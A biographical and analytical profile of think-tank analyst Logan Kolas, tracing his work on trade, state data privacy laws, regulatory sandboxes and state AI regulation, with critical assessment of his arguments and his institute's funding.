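# Logan Kolas: career and technology policy work

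## From trade to technology policy: Heritage, Cato and the Buckeye Institute, 2017 to 2024

Logan Kolas is director of technology policy at the American Consumer Institute, a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that favours competition and light regulation over government direction. He criticises many of the artificial intelligence (AI) laws that American states have proposed or passed. State law matters here because Congress has often not regulated new technology. In *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, counts more than 20 state privacy laws since 2018 and no national one.

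Opponents of this arrangement call it a patchwork, meaning that a company operating nationally must follow different state rules on the same subject. Montana's privacy law, for example, applies to businesses that process the data of 50,000 consumers, while most other states set the threshold at 100,000. The usual proposed remedy is federal preemption, in which Congress passes a national law that displaces state law on the same subject.

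A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products under supervision with some rules temporarily waived. In *Policy Solutions for More Innovation*, Kolas (2021) described how one could work for financial technology, or fintech, in Ohio. A firm first identifies the law or licensing requirement that keeps its product off the market. It then applies to the state, explaining how the product helps consumers and how the firm will keep them safe. Regulators accept or reject the application and give their reasons. An accepted firm sells to a limited group of customers while regulators watch. When the trial ends, regulators decide which rules, if any, should apply to the product from then on.

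Kolas is from Cincinnati. He has a bachelor's degree in economics and political science from George Washington University and a master's in applied economics from the University of Maryland, according to the author note in Hederman and Kolas's *A Healthcare World Reimagined* (2024), which doesn't include the year of either degree.

### Trade at Heritage and Cato

Kolas's earliest dated article is about tariffs. In fall 2017 he was a member of the Young Leaders Program, the internship program of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. On 15 December, between two rounds of talks to renegotiate the North American Free Trade Agreement, Kolas and Tyrrell (2017) published *How Tariffs and Regressive Trade Policies Hurt the Poor*, which described tariffs as taxes on Americans. They argued that a tax on imports, unlike income tax, takes a larger share of income from the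 poor than from the rich, and put the cost to the poorest fifth of households at about $95 a year.

Later research supports the point about who pays. American University's *Distributional Consequences of Trade Wars* estimates that the tariffs that followed on Chinese consumer goods took slightly more than 1 percent of after-tax income from the lowest-income consumers and 0.17 percent from the highest-income consumers.

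Kolas wrote three more trade articles for the Daily Signal, the news site that Heritage then ran. The site's author page, *Logan Kolas*, lists them without dates below the tariff article, so they probably came out earlier. According to their titles, the articles argued that curbing washing machine imports could cost American jobs (with Tori K. Smith), that free trade leads to higher incomes and more employment (with Tyrrell), and that foreign carmakers invest in the United States because of its business-friendly climate (with Bryan Riley).

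The Trump administration imposed tariffs on washing machines in 2018, which put the earlier warning to the test. The prices of washers and dryers rose by about $90 each, according to The Dispatch, a conservative magazine. The US International Trade Commission found in 2023 that the tariffs had not saved the American manufacturers that asked for them and had instead boosted new Korean-owned factories elsewhere in the country. Free traders were right about prices, but the effect on jobs is less clear because the new factories also hire Americans.

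Kolas also worked on trade at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He was a research associate at its Herbert A. Stiefel Center for Trade Policy Studies, according to the author note in Hederman and Kolas. There he studied how trade affects employment, how taxes on trade affect state and federal policy, and what regulation costs businesses and families. Ginn (2026), in *AI Regulation Is Going Off the Rails with Logan Kolas*, a podcast episode with a short biography, also mentions the job but doesn't give its title. No published biography dates the job. It most likely followed the Heritage programme, and it ended before March 2021, when Kolas was already writing for the Buckeye Institute.

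### Taxes, workers and visas in Ohio

Kolas was an economic policy analyst at the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, Ohio. The institute lists his subjects as state and local taxes, state budgets, technology and labour markets. According to the author note in his *Key Principles for State Data Privacy Laws* (2023), he modelled taxes and budgets for states including Iowa, Louisiana, New Hampshire and North Carolina, and estimated how many jobs various states would lose to a $15 minimum wage. His estimate for West Virginia was nearly 18,000.

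Kolas began writing about technology with the fintech brief of March 2021, which started a series on innovation in Ohio that ran into 2022. Much of this work was still about the labour market. *Ohio's Global Fight for Talent* urged the state to retrain its own workers while drawing others from elsewhere. In July 2023, Kolas proposed state-based visas, under which a state would work with the federal government to admit skilled workers suited to its local economy. He argued in RealClearPolicy that planners in Washington had again failed to keep pace with what producers and consumers need. The Buckeye Institute's dated list of his work, *Logan Kolas*, includes two more pieces on the same idea from that summer, in Cleveland.com and the Dayton Daily News.

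Two weeks after the RealClearPolicy article, Kolas was telling states not to tailor their privacy laws to local demands. The two positions are inconsistent on whether Washington or the states should decide, but the policies differ in how much they burden companies in other states. A visa for an engineer in Dayton has little effect on a company in Iowa, whereas a privacy law written in Sacramento binds any company with enough customers in California. Kolas discussed the division of labour between the federal government and the states more generally on the Cato Institute podcast *States versus Feds in Emerging Tech*, which is undated but from his Buckeye years. It covered the technologies in which the federal government should play only a limited part in setting rules.

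### The price of a privacy patchwork

By August 2023, twelve states had passed comprehensive privacy laws. That month, in the Buckeye Institute brief *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023), Kolas argued that each new law adds costs for companies far from the state that passed it, and that small companies suffer most. He wrote that these costs could reach $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

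The figure is from ITIF. In January 2022, Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold projected it as the annual out-of-state cost if every state passed its own privacy law, but only a dozen states had done so in 2023. ITIF also had an interest in the result. *Why Congress Should Pass Data Privacy Legislation* (Johnson and Castro, 2022) argued for a federal law on the day the cost study appeared, and Castro worked on both. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but a second one from somebody with no position on preemption would be a useful check.

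The California attorney general's office had projected that the state's privacy law would cost $55 billion, about 1.8 percent of the state's output. That estimate left out what companies would spend on complying with other states' laws. ITIF put the cost at $46 billion for Californians and a further $32 billion for businesses and consumers elsewhere. The people paying that $32 billion cannot vote in California, which is the best argument for treating privacy as a national matter.

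Supporters of state laws reply that most of the expense comes at the start and falls as compliance gets easier. Kolas thought this unlikely, because legislatures keep adding features and other states keep adding laws. He cited a finding by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, that seven in ten organisations had systems that would not scale to meet new privacy rules.

Kolas preferred a federal law that overrode state law, provided it was clear and concise and limited the power of the agencies enforcing it. Congress had stalled over whether such a law should override state law and whether it should let individuals sue (a private right of action). Most of California's delegation had opposed overriding their state's law. So Kolas proposed measures that states could take without Congress.

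The first was an affirmative defence, which would let a company accused of breaking the privacy law defend itself by showing that it followed the privacy framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes voluntary standards. Because NIST revises the framework regularly, companies would have a reason to keep improving, and they could follow the same practices in every state that adopted the defence. Kolas also wanted states to form compacts, formal agreements to enforce identical privacy laws. Ohio and Tennessee might lead one built on the NIST defence and California another, and Congress could see which attracted more members. No state had used a compact for privacy. The Constitution requires Congress to approve some compacts, but Kolas argued that these would not need approval because they would not reduce federal power. He granted that lawsuits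 could follow. If states did not form a compact, he thought they should copy an existing law as closely as they could, as they had done with the Uniform Commercial Code, the common set of rules for business transactions.

Critics call the NIST defence a giveaway to business. Kolas answers that firms adopt a standard more readily when it protects them in court, which is reasonable but limited. His case for uniformity faces a harder objection. The legal scholar Schwartz (2026) argues on federalism grounds that states should keep making privacy law, noting that Congress has passed no general privacy law and has almost stopped legislating on privacy even for single sectors. Kolas's favourite provision supports this argument, because the NIST defence would not exist if Ohio and Tennessee had each picked a model and stuck to it, as he advised. Ohio legislators devised it in a bill that never passed,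 and Tennessee's then enacted it. By Kolas's own account, the change made Tennessee an outlier whose law costs companies more to comply with.

Kolas (2023) was less patient with Congress in an op-ed for The Hill that October, writing that "it cannot be trusted to pass responsible, comprehensive data privacy rules" and asking states to pass virtually identical laws. He has since called for a national framework on AI, which is closer to the first choice in the August brief. Congress was still divided on privacy in 2026. House Republicans were backing the SECURE Data Act, which would replace the state laws with a single standard. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Fitzgerald told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center that Americans need stronger protection.

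### Opting in and opting out

*Key Principles for State Data Privacy Laws*, also from October 2023, covers what a state law should contain. Kolas criticized both existing models. American federal law protects particular kinds of data, such as health and financial records, and he thought it had been too generous to businesses and had lost them the public's trust. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct and delete data about themselves across the whole economy. Kolas objected that these rights create something like property in data, which he said nobody can own because many people can use it at once, as they do a road. He also blamed the GDPR for entrenching large companies. He cited, among other studies, one by three Oxford economists that found that profits fell 8.1 percent at businesses exposed to the regulation while the largest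 technology companies lost nothing.

The most contested of his eight principles is that companies should be free to collect data unless a person opts out. The alternative, opt-in, requires them to get consent first. Kolas had two main reasons. First, less data makes advertising less accurate, which hurts small firms selling directly to consumers more than it hurts large ones. Second, people say they value privacy but rarely pay for it. In one study, 86 percent of respondents would pay nothing for more privacy on Google.

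Critics of opt-out rules argue that users know far less than companies about what happens to their data, so many give up more than they would choose to. Kolas replied that when Apple told iPhone users they could refuse tracking by apps, 94 percent refused. To Kolas this proved that people do use an opt-out when told about it, and that they will always take a benefit that seems free. But Apple's prompt made apps ask before they tracked anyone, which is how opt-in works. If 94 percent refuse when asked, a rule that treats silence as consent will go against what most of them want. Another study he cited raises a similar problem, because most Americans in it would pay only $5 a month for privacy but would want $80 a month to give companies access to their data. With a gap that wide, the outcome depends mostly on the default, which is what the two sides disagree about.

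Other principles are better supported. Kolas pointed out that a right to see one's data can expose it, because a company must first establish who is asking. In 2018 a hacker got into the Spotify account of Jean Yang, a technology executive, and used the GDPR's right of access to obtain her home address and card details. Kolas proposed that privacy laws not require companies to collect data they would not otherwise hold. He also wanted to require police and other agencies to get a warrant or subpoena before collecting personal data from technology companies, and he complained that governments avoid the constitutional limits on searches by buying data from brokers.

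The remaining proposals mostly protect business. Companies could charge more to customers who withhold their data, and could choose how to present their privacy notices. The law would apply mainly to firms that make their money from personal data. It would encourage risk assessments without requiring them, and only the state attorney general could enforce it. Kolas cited Illinois as a warning about private lawsuits. The state supreme court ruled there in 2019 that people could sue under a biometric data law without having suffered harm, and hundreds of suits followed. Under Kolas's plan, a person would have no recourse if the attorney general did not pursue their complaint.

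### A sandbox nobody entered

After the 2021 brief, Ohio created a fintech sandbox through Senate Bill 249. The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes sandboxes, called Buckeye instrumental in winning the legislature's unanimous support. Kolas (2024) reported in *A Sandbox for Everything* that the programme had not accepted any applicants by January 2024. Ohio was not unusual, as only five of 20 state sandboxes had attracted any participants, according to counts from 2022.

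Kolas gave several reasons. Most regulation in the United States is federal, and a state can waive only its own rules. Most sandboxes admit a single industry, and most let firms stay only about two years, after which the old rules may still apply. He proposed that Ohio open its sandbox to every regulated industry, or at least create the country's first AI sandbox, and that it let firms stay indefinitely. He also wanted Ohio's participants enrolled automatically in the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sandbox programmes.

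Only the last of these deals with federal rules, the first problem on his list, and Ohio could not do it alone because the bureau would have to agree. It would not help drone makers or medical device companies, which answer to other federal agencies. Indefinite participation is a significant departure from the model Kolas described in 2021, in which firms tested for a limited time and then graduated. A firm that never has to graduate has a standing exemption that its competitors outside the sandbox lack. One purpose of sandboxes, according to the Mercatus Center's *Ohio Should Consider Creating Regulatory Sandboxes*, is to help innovators design products that comply with the law, and a waiver without an end date gives them less reason to do so.

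The idea of a universal sandbox has outlasted Kolas's time in Ohio. By May 2024 legislators had a bill to create one, with an advisory committee and a regulatory relief office to run it, according to Briggs's *H.B. 476 Bill Analysis* (2024) for the legislature's research staff. A successor, House Bill 176, followed in 2025. Buckeye's testimony for it, *Using Universal Sandboxes to Boost Innovation* (2025), linked to Kolas's brief, which shows that Buckeye still relied on it. The House had passed the bill by 25 March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives, but whether the brief influenced any legislator is unknown.

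### AI in healthcare

Kolas wrote his last major report for Buckeye with Rea Hederman, the institute's vice president of policy. Published on 1 April 2024, it brought the privacy and sandbox work together. Hederman and Kolas began by describing an ageing country short of medical staff, where administration can take up to a third of health spending and medical errors contribute to roughly 100,000 early deaths a year. They said AI could help by reading scans, catching prescription errors and taking notes. They cited a system that had raised survival rates by warning doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

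They saw government as the threat. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required federal agencies to draw up AI rules and developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. State legislatures were considering more than 400 AI bills. Privacy laws also mattered because medical AI learns from patient data. They put the cost of one customer's request to see and delete data at $1,400, so a hundred requests would take more than a fifth of a typical AI start-up's $655,000 annual budget but would be a negligible expense for Google. They also cited ITIF's cost estimate for privacy laws, $98 billion to $112 billion, as a sign of what a patchwork of AI laws might do, though the estimate was made before generative AI took off.

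To prevent bias, lawmakers may require an algorithm to perform equally well for every group. Hederman and Kolas warned that developers might comply in the easiest way, by making it worse for the patients it serves best. Oxford researchers call this levelling down, and in cancer screening it could mean too few tests. Hederman and Kolas also argued that hiding race and sex from the software can backfire, because diseases affect groups at different rates. They preferred to give developers more data, from more kinds of patients, under better security.

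They made five recommendations:

- The law should presume a new technology innocent, so that regulators must show harm before they restrict it.
- Congress should write the rules itself and stop delegating them to agencies.
- Governments should rely first on "soft law", such as voluntary standards, certification and insurance requirements.
- States and the federal government should build sandboxes for AI.
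- States should harmonise their privacy and AI rules through compacts.

The presumption of innocence is the hardest of these to defend in medicine, where the evidence of harm is an injured patient. Hederman and Kolas themselves write that, for lack of data, developers have been working out errors in their algorithms while doctors were already using those algorithms to make decisions about care. They take this as a reason to open up more data, but it is at least as good a reason to require testing before a hospital can use the product, which a presumption of innocence would rule out. The sandbox is the better answer because its trials are supervised. Hederman made it the centre of a follow-up a year later, after President Trump had rescinded the Biden order. In *Advancing Healthcare Technology*, Hederman (2025) acknowledged that most Americans worry that care providers are adopting AI too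 fast, and argued that supervised trials would build trust.

Kolas had left by then. On 15 July 2024, three and a half months after the healthcare report, he and Trey Price submitted a comment on competition in AI to the Justice Department under the American Consumer Institute's name.

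## Technology policy director at the American Consumer Institute

Based on the Justice Department comment, Kolas most likely moved to the American Consumer Institute (ACI) between April and July 2024. The short biography that Ginn published gives no date or reason for the move. It is also unclear whether he joined as director of technology policy or took that title later. The earliest known dated document that gives him the title is *New Hampshire Digital Choice Act* (2026), testimony he sent to a New Hampshire House committee on 13 January 2026.

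At ACI, Kolas leads research on AI, data privacy and emerging technology. In April 2026, he and Ginn discussed bans on algorithmic pricing (the use of software to set or recommend prices), taxes on automation, and laws requiring AI systems to be fair. According to Ginn's summary, such measures often raise costs and slow job growth despite their good intentions, and AI is not the "Wild West" because laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to it. Kolas prefers rules that treat all technologies alike, along with the regulatory sandboxes he promoted in Ohio.

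The point about existing law is strongest for old offences committed with new tools, such as a scam run through a chatbot. It is weaker when people cannot tell that software made a decision about them, because someone who never learns they were discriminated against can make little use of a law against discrimination.

### ACI and its donors

ACI has been a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code since August 2007, so donors can deduct their gifts. In his testimony, Kolas called it an independent institution that promotes consumer welfare by improving public understanding of how regulation affects consumers in a free market.

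ACI had revenue of $1.48 million in 2024, spending of $1.53 million and assets of $1.91 million, according to the tax filings summarised in ProPublica's *American Consumer Institute Center For Citizen Research*. It had 12 employees in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *American Consumer Institute Center for Citizen Research*. It was much smaller in 2018, when its revenue was about $538,000 and two-thirds of its spending went on pay for officers and directors.

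Those older figures come from *American Consumer Institute Center for Citizen Research*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. The profile lists ACI as an associate member of the State Policy Network, a coalition of state free-market groups, and as a partner of the Atlas Network, which connects similar groups worldwide.

ACI also works with such groups directly. In 2018 it organised a coalition of 11 that urged the Environmental Protection Agency to revoke California's permission to set its own car emission standards, according to the *American Consumer Institute* page on SourceWatch, a wiki run by the left-leaning Center for Media and Democracy. ACI objected that the permission let California depart from federal policy, and Kolas makes a similar complaint about the state's privacy law.

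Critics have long accused ACI of representing telecommunications companies rather than consumers. SourceWatch cites Karl Bode, who made this charge in DSL Reports in 2006, and Lee Fang, who reported in Vice in June 2014 that MyWireless.org, a foundation controlled by mobile phone industry lobbyists, had partly funded ACI since 2010. SourceWatch puts the total at $180,000 or more. ACI's revenue from 2010 to 2013 was about $1.04 million, so if all the money came in those years, it made up about a sixth of the institute's income.

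Critics also point to ACI's president, Stephen Pociask, a former chief economist of Bell Atlantic, which became Verizon. In 2017 Pociask called for an end to the legal basis for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Verizon and AT&T were lobbying for the same change.

ACI does not disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch identified two from the donors' own tax filings. The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade group, gave money between 2014 and 2019, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave between 2016 and 2018.

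ACI says that other consumer groups often represent special interests or small subsets of consumers, and that it offers "real economic analysis" instead. In September 2025, the charity evaluator Give.org listed eight standards that ACI did not meet, including those on board oversight, annual reports and website disclosures (*American Consumer Institute Center for Citizen Research*, 2025). The standard on conflicts of interest was not among them.

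The payments and shared positions are good reasons to ask about a conflict of interest, but they don't show that a donor shaped any particular finding. The payments that SourceWatch and InfluenceWatch describe predate 2020. ACI's revenue has nearly tripled since 2018, and there is no public list of who provides it, so outsiders can't test either the charge of donor influence or ACI's claim to independence for the years Kolas has worked there. Kolas had argued for free trade and light regulation for years before he joined, so ACI's donors are not the source of his views, but they could still influence which subjects ACI pays him to study.

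### New Hampshire's Digital Choice Act

In January 2026, Kolas returned to data privacy, the subject of his 2023 papers, when he testified on House Bill 1589, the Digital Choice Act. The bill combined data portability, which is people's ability to download their data from one service and take it to another, with an interoperability mandate. Such a mandate legally requires a service to exchange data with other services.

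Under the bill, New Hampshire residents could get a copy of the personal data a social media company held about them, or have the company delete it. The company would also have to build an interface, based on a public technical standard free of licensing fees and patent restrictions, that other services could connect to. Users would choose which parts of their "social graph" to share, and with which services. The companies would then exchange that data continuously and in real time. They could charge a reasonable fee for heavy use of the interface and keep their ranking systems and their own inferences about users secret. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

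Kolas's objection depends on what a social graph contains. New Hampshire General Court's *HB1589 (2026) Detail* (2026) defines it as data representing "a person's connections and interactions within a social media service". Kolas took this to include other people's responses to a user. If Ben comments on a photograph Ana posted, then on his reading the comment is part of Ana's interactions, and she could export it to another service without Ben's agreement. The bill excluded messages and responses that Ben had marked private, which Kolas called wise, but not his public comments and likes. Kolas concluded that the bill went further than the portability rules in many state privacy laws, because it gave one person a right to another person's data.

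The bill's text supports this less clearly than Kolas suggested. After the general definition, it lists what a social graph includes: the user's own content, their connections, their responses to other people's content, their public profile, and the metadata and references that link these together. The list does not mention other people's responses to the user's content, such as Ben's comment on Ana's photograph. Kolas's reading is still possible, because a list introduced by "includes" need not be complete, and there would be little point in excluding other users' private responses if the bill did not cover their responses at all.

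His description fits Utah's law much better. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025) expressly includes "other users' responses to the person's content" in its definition of a social graph. Kolas praised Utah's light-touch approach to privacy but said its legislature had made a mistake in 2025 by passing the law, which New Hampshire now risked copying. The Utah House approved it 64 to 1, according to KSL's *A Utah representative's bold move to rein in Big Tech*.

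New Hampshire's bill left out the provision that Kolas most disliked. It also contained wording that Utah's 2025 law lacked and that Utah adopted only in 2026, such as a clause on "relational references". The sponsors were probably working from a newer draft of the same model that no longer included the provision.

Utah soon removed other users' responses from its definition too. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) made that change, delayed the law's start from July 2026 to July 2027, and required Ben's consent before a company could share his data as part of Ana's social graph. Doug Fiefia, who had sponsored the original law, introduced the amendments two weeks after Kolas's testimony, and the governor signed them, according to LegiList's *HB 408* (2026). There is no sign that the testimony prompted them, but they show that the problem Kolas described was real in Utah.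 New Hampshire's bill required "the user's consent" without specifying whether that meant Ben's as well as Ana's, so Kolas was right that it protected bystanders poorly, even if he overstated what Ana could export.

Kolas added that the European Union, despite its strict approach to privacy, does not extend portability to other people's data. He cited a 2019 article in the technology newsletter Stratechery rather than EU law, so this comparison is weaker than the one with Utah.

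In *Comments on House Bill 1589*, written for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Shekhovtsova and Rosenbaum (2026) made a similar argument that does not depend on who owns a comment. A user's connections are other people's accounts, so exporting a social graph always reveals something about those people. If they had marked the information private, a company would have to ask each of them for consent or send it without asking. Shekhovtsova and Rosenbaum also objected that companies would have to send data to services whose security they considered inadequate.

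Other groups opposed the bill on similar grounds. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which had joined ACI's 2018 campaign on car emissions, told the committee that the bill would sacrifice privacy. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, warned that hackers could exploit the interfaces and that the bill violated the First Amendment.

Supporters of these laws want to reduce lock-in, where people stay on a social network because they would lose their posts and contacts if they left. New Hampshire's bill included a finding that companies had prevented users from easily sharing posts and interactions across platforms. McBaine (2025), in *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America*, argued that if users could leave more easily, platforms would have to compete by offering safer and better services. McBaine wrote for Project Liberty, an organisation founded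 by Frank McCourt that helped pass Utah's law and then offered to help other states do the same. Project Liberty compares the idea to sending email from Gmail to iCloud, or keeping a phone number when changing provider.

The phone number comparison leaves out the hard part, which is that a social graph records relationships with other people, whereas a phone number concerns only one customer. Those relationships are also why supporters want people to be able to take the graph with them, since a new network is not much use to people without their friends. Letting people export only their own posts would resolve Kolas's objection but remove much of the benefit. Utah's amended law is a reasonable compromise because it lets people move their connections but requires that other people be asked before their data is shared. It will work less well if most people ignore the request.

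Kolas prefers interoperability that companies develop voluntarily. His example is the Data Transfer Initiative, a project led by companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, also supports his case. According to Harvard's Ash Center, it uses ActivityPub, an open protocol also used by the smaller network Mastodon. But with voluntary projects, the largest companies decide how much to open up, and they have the most to lose when users leave.

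The New Hampshire committee held a hearing on 15 January and voted 16 to 0 on 4 February to recommend that the House find the bill "inexpedient to legislate", the state's term for rejecting a bill. The House rejected it by voice vote on 19 February, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1589-FN* (2026).

Representative Keith Ammon gave the committee's reasons in the New Hampshire House's *House Calendar* (2026). The bill was vulnerable to constitutional challenge, and the state would struggle to enforce it against platforms based elsewhere. Ammon cited the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech and the dormant Commerce Clause, which restricts how far a state can burden trade with other states. He also noted testimony about cybersecurity and data harvesting by third parties, and that major platforms already let users download and delete their data. The state's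 Department of Justice expected to need at least one more attorney and a technologist for enforcement, which could cost $100,000 to $500,000 a year, and the bill provided no funding.

Kolas got the result he wanted, but Ammon's statement does not mention Kolas's main argument, that users could export other people's comments and likes. The committee's reasons are closer to NetChoice's constitutional objections. The Commerce Clause concern resembles Kolas's 2023 argument that state privacy laws impose costs on companies elsewhere, but he did not raise it in this testimony.

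### Published commentary

Ginn's biography lists The Hill and RealClearPolicy among the outlets that have published Kolas's commentary. The Buckeye Institute credits the two Ohio newspaper pieces on visas to itself without naming a writer. Kolas probably wrote them, since the institute credits his signed article in The Hill the same way.

| Outlet | Example | Date | Kolas's role |
|---|---|---|---|
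| Daily Signal | *How Tariffs and Regressive Trade Policies Hurt the Poor* | 15 December 2017 | Signed article, with Tyrrell |
| RealClearPolicy | *The Supply Chain Case for State-Based Visas* | 28 July 2023 | Signed article |
| The Hill | *On data privacy, look to the states and not to Europe for solutions* | 13 October 2023 | Signed article |
| Cleveland.com | *End the federal immigration monopoly* | 14 July 2023 | Probable author; credited to Buckeye |
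| Dayton Daily News | *Help wanted: More bright minds in Dayton* | 11 September 2023 | Probable author; credited to Buckeye |
| Let People Prosper, Ginn's podcast | *AI Regulation Is Going Off the Rails with Logan Kolas* | 16 April 2026 | Interview |

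## The 2026 ranking of state AI laws and the replies to it

By early March 2026, Kolas had gone from opposing individual bills to ranking them. The American Consumer Institute (ACI) and one of its past donors, the R Street Institute, published *The AI Terrible Ten*, a list of the state AI policies they thought were worst. R Street's summary lists no authors, but Kolas is almost certainly one of them, because he co-wrote *AI Policy Contagion*, a March 2026 R Street article that refers to *The AI Terrible Ten* as "our" report.

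ACI and R Street sorted state measures into ten categories and named the worst in each.

| Rank | Category | Law or bill named | Signed by the governor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI fairness and anti-bias laws | Colorado's Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence Act | Yes |
| 2 | Precautionary rules, which restrict a technology until someone shows it is safe | Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act | No |
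| 3 | Algorithmic pricing regulations | New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act and California's amendments to the Cartwright Act, its antitrust law | Yes, both |
| 4 | Automation taxes | New York's Robot Tax Act | No |
| 5 | Omnibus AI packages | Florida's Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights | No |
| 6 | Bans on AI mental healthcare | Nevada's AB 406 | Yes |
| 7 | Safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems | New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Yes |
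| 8 | Content provenance and transparency | California's AI Transparency Act amendments | Yes |
| 9 | Ownership of models and their output | Arkansas's law on model training and generated content | Yes |
| 10 | Heavier penalties for crimes involving AI | Michigan's amendments to its penal code | No |

The summary gives no criteria for the order, and *AI Policy Contagion* explains only first place. Bills against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unfair differences in how an automated system treats groups of people, rank first because they keep spreading and could bring European-style regulation. Without criteria, it is hard to see why an unsigned Hawaii bill ranks five places above the RAISE Act, which binds the companies building the most powerful models.

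The Arkansas law's place on the list is also puzzling, because free-market groups usually welcome clear property rights. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a survey of state laws for the Institute for Family Studies (Hayden, 2026), the law generally lets people own the models and content they create and the training data they acquire, provided they infringe no copyright and are not doing the work for an employer. Kolas argued in 2023 that nobody can own data, which may explain why the law was included.

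### The four model bills

ACI and R Street recommend four model bills, which are draft laws that an outside organisation writes for legislators to adopt. All four come from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that works with state legislators. ALEC describes them as follows:

- The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2024, sets up a state office of AI policy with a few basic duties.
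- The Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act confirms that discrimination already illegal under state civil rights law remains illegal when someone uses AI to commit it.
- The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act stops a state from taxing AI differently from other technologies.
- The Right to Compute Act creates a right to own and use computing resources. Any restriction must be "narrowly tailored" and necessary to a compelling government interest.

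A right-to-compute law would change the most. Montana passed the first in 2025, and four more states were considering one by March 2026. Kolas argues that these laws do not ban regulation and that their test should be the benchmark for all regulation, especially of life-changing technologies. But American courts normally reserve a test like this for laws that restrict fundamental rights such as free speech, and an ordinary business regulation needs only a rational basis. Under a right to compute, a state could lose in court over a rule that would be routine in any other industry. The law is also hard to reconcile with Kolas's preference for treating all technologies alike, since computing would have a protection that cars and medicines lack.

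### What existing law covers

Kolas's first argument against the ten measures is that existing laws already apply to AI. *AI Policy Contagion* points out that Democratic attorneys general in Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey have published surveys of the consumer protection, civil rights and other statutes they can use against AI. Federal laws also cover these areas, and American trial lawyers are quick to sue. The surveys are good evidence for the argument because the attorneys general have no obvious interest in playing down the need for new laws.

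*Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* by Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) is the most careful test of the claim. Frazier had argued for preemption that year with Adam Thierer of R Street. The three found that existing law often does apply. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if an algorithm made the decision, and federal employment law covers hiring software.

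They also found gaps. Most states do not forbid insurers from using data that closely tracks a protected characteristic such as religion, and many insurance laws prohibit only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove when nobody knows how a model reached its decision. Insurers do not have to test their models for accuracy. General consumer protection laws usually apply only after someone is harmed and do not require companies to audit their systems beforehand.

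Colorado's 2024 law aimed to close that last gap by requiring developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and requiring users to assess the effects of their systems. ALEC's anti-discrimination bill would leave the gap open because it only restates current law. Kolas is right that existing laws apply to AI, but that doesn't settle whether checking for harm in advance is worth the cost.

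Both regulating AI in mental healthcare and leaving it unregulated could be dangerous. Kolas says Nevada and Illinois have effectively banned AI assistance during a shortage of mental health workers, "endangering lives in the process". Hayden cites lawsuits over the suicides of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots. He also notes that the Illinois law bars AI from treating anyone but lets therapists use it for tasks such as transcribing sessions if the patient consents. Neither Kolas nor Hayden offers evidence on whether such laws cause more deaths than they prevent.

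### Counting the patchwork

Kolas also argues that differing state rules raise costs. *AI Policy Contagion* opens by citing more than 1,500 AI-related bills before state legislatures. Critics reply that most bills fail and that many that pass place no duties on AI companies. Winters and Weiland (2025) made this point in *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America six months before the ranking appeared. They also noted that AI bills were only about 0.4 percent of all state legislation, and that 62 percent of the AI bills signed in 2025 came from states Donald Trump had won.

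| Count | Bills | Became law | Laws that regulate companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winters and Weiland, 2025, to August | 1,065 | 219 | No figure for this group |
| Privacy professionals' tracker cited by Winters and Weiland, 2025, to July | 56 general bills on the private sector | 6 | 6 |
| Hayden, 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| Hayden, 2023 to 2025 | Counted enacted laws only | 276 | 33, in 12 states |

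The totals differ, probably because each database defines an AI bill differently, but they all show that the number of bills is a poor measure of the rules companies must follow. Many of the laws in Hayden's count fund university research, set up task forces or govern the state's own use of AI.

A few laws can still be expensive. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress that Kolas signed in January, more than 40 groups warned that a few states could effectively set national standards. That is a better argument for preemption than the number of bills, because one California law can affect a company more than twenty task forces elsewhere.

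Beyond the numbers, Hayden argues that states are reaching a consensus because their laws share the same concerns, including human control of important decisions, openness about the use of AI, and liability for harm. But states can share a concern and still impose different duties, and Hayden acknowledges that definitions vary. According to Hayden, California's chatbot law requires a disclosure at the start of a conversation and again at intervals, while Maine's requires one only where a reasonable customer might otherwise be deceived. A company operating in both states has to track the difference.

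Kolas's metaphor of contagion weakens his own side's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because states that copy one another end up with more similar laws, which are cheaper to comply with. The ACLU (2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills by computer and showed how similarities between them can reveal the reach of model legislation. In 2023, Kolas told states to copy existing privacy laws. His objection to the spread of Colorado's law must therefore be mainly to what the law requires, and a national law with the same requirements would not satisfy him.

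The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found legislators moving from sweeping frameworks to narrower rules based on transparency, so not all states were heading towards heavier regulation. ACI and R Street, by contrast, describe an "overwhelming trend" towards micromanagement.

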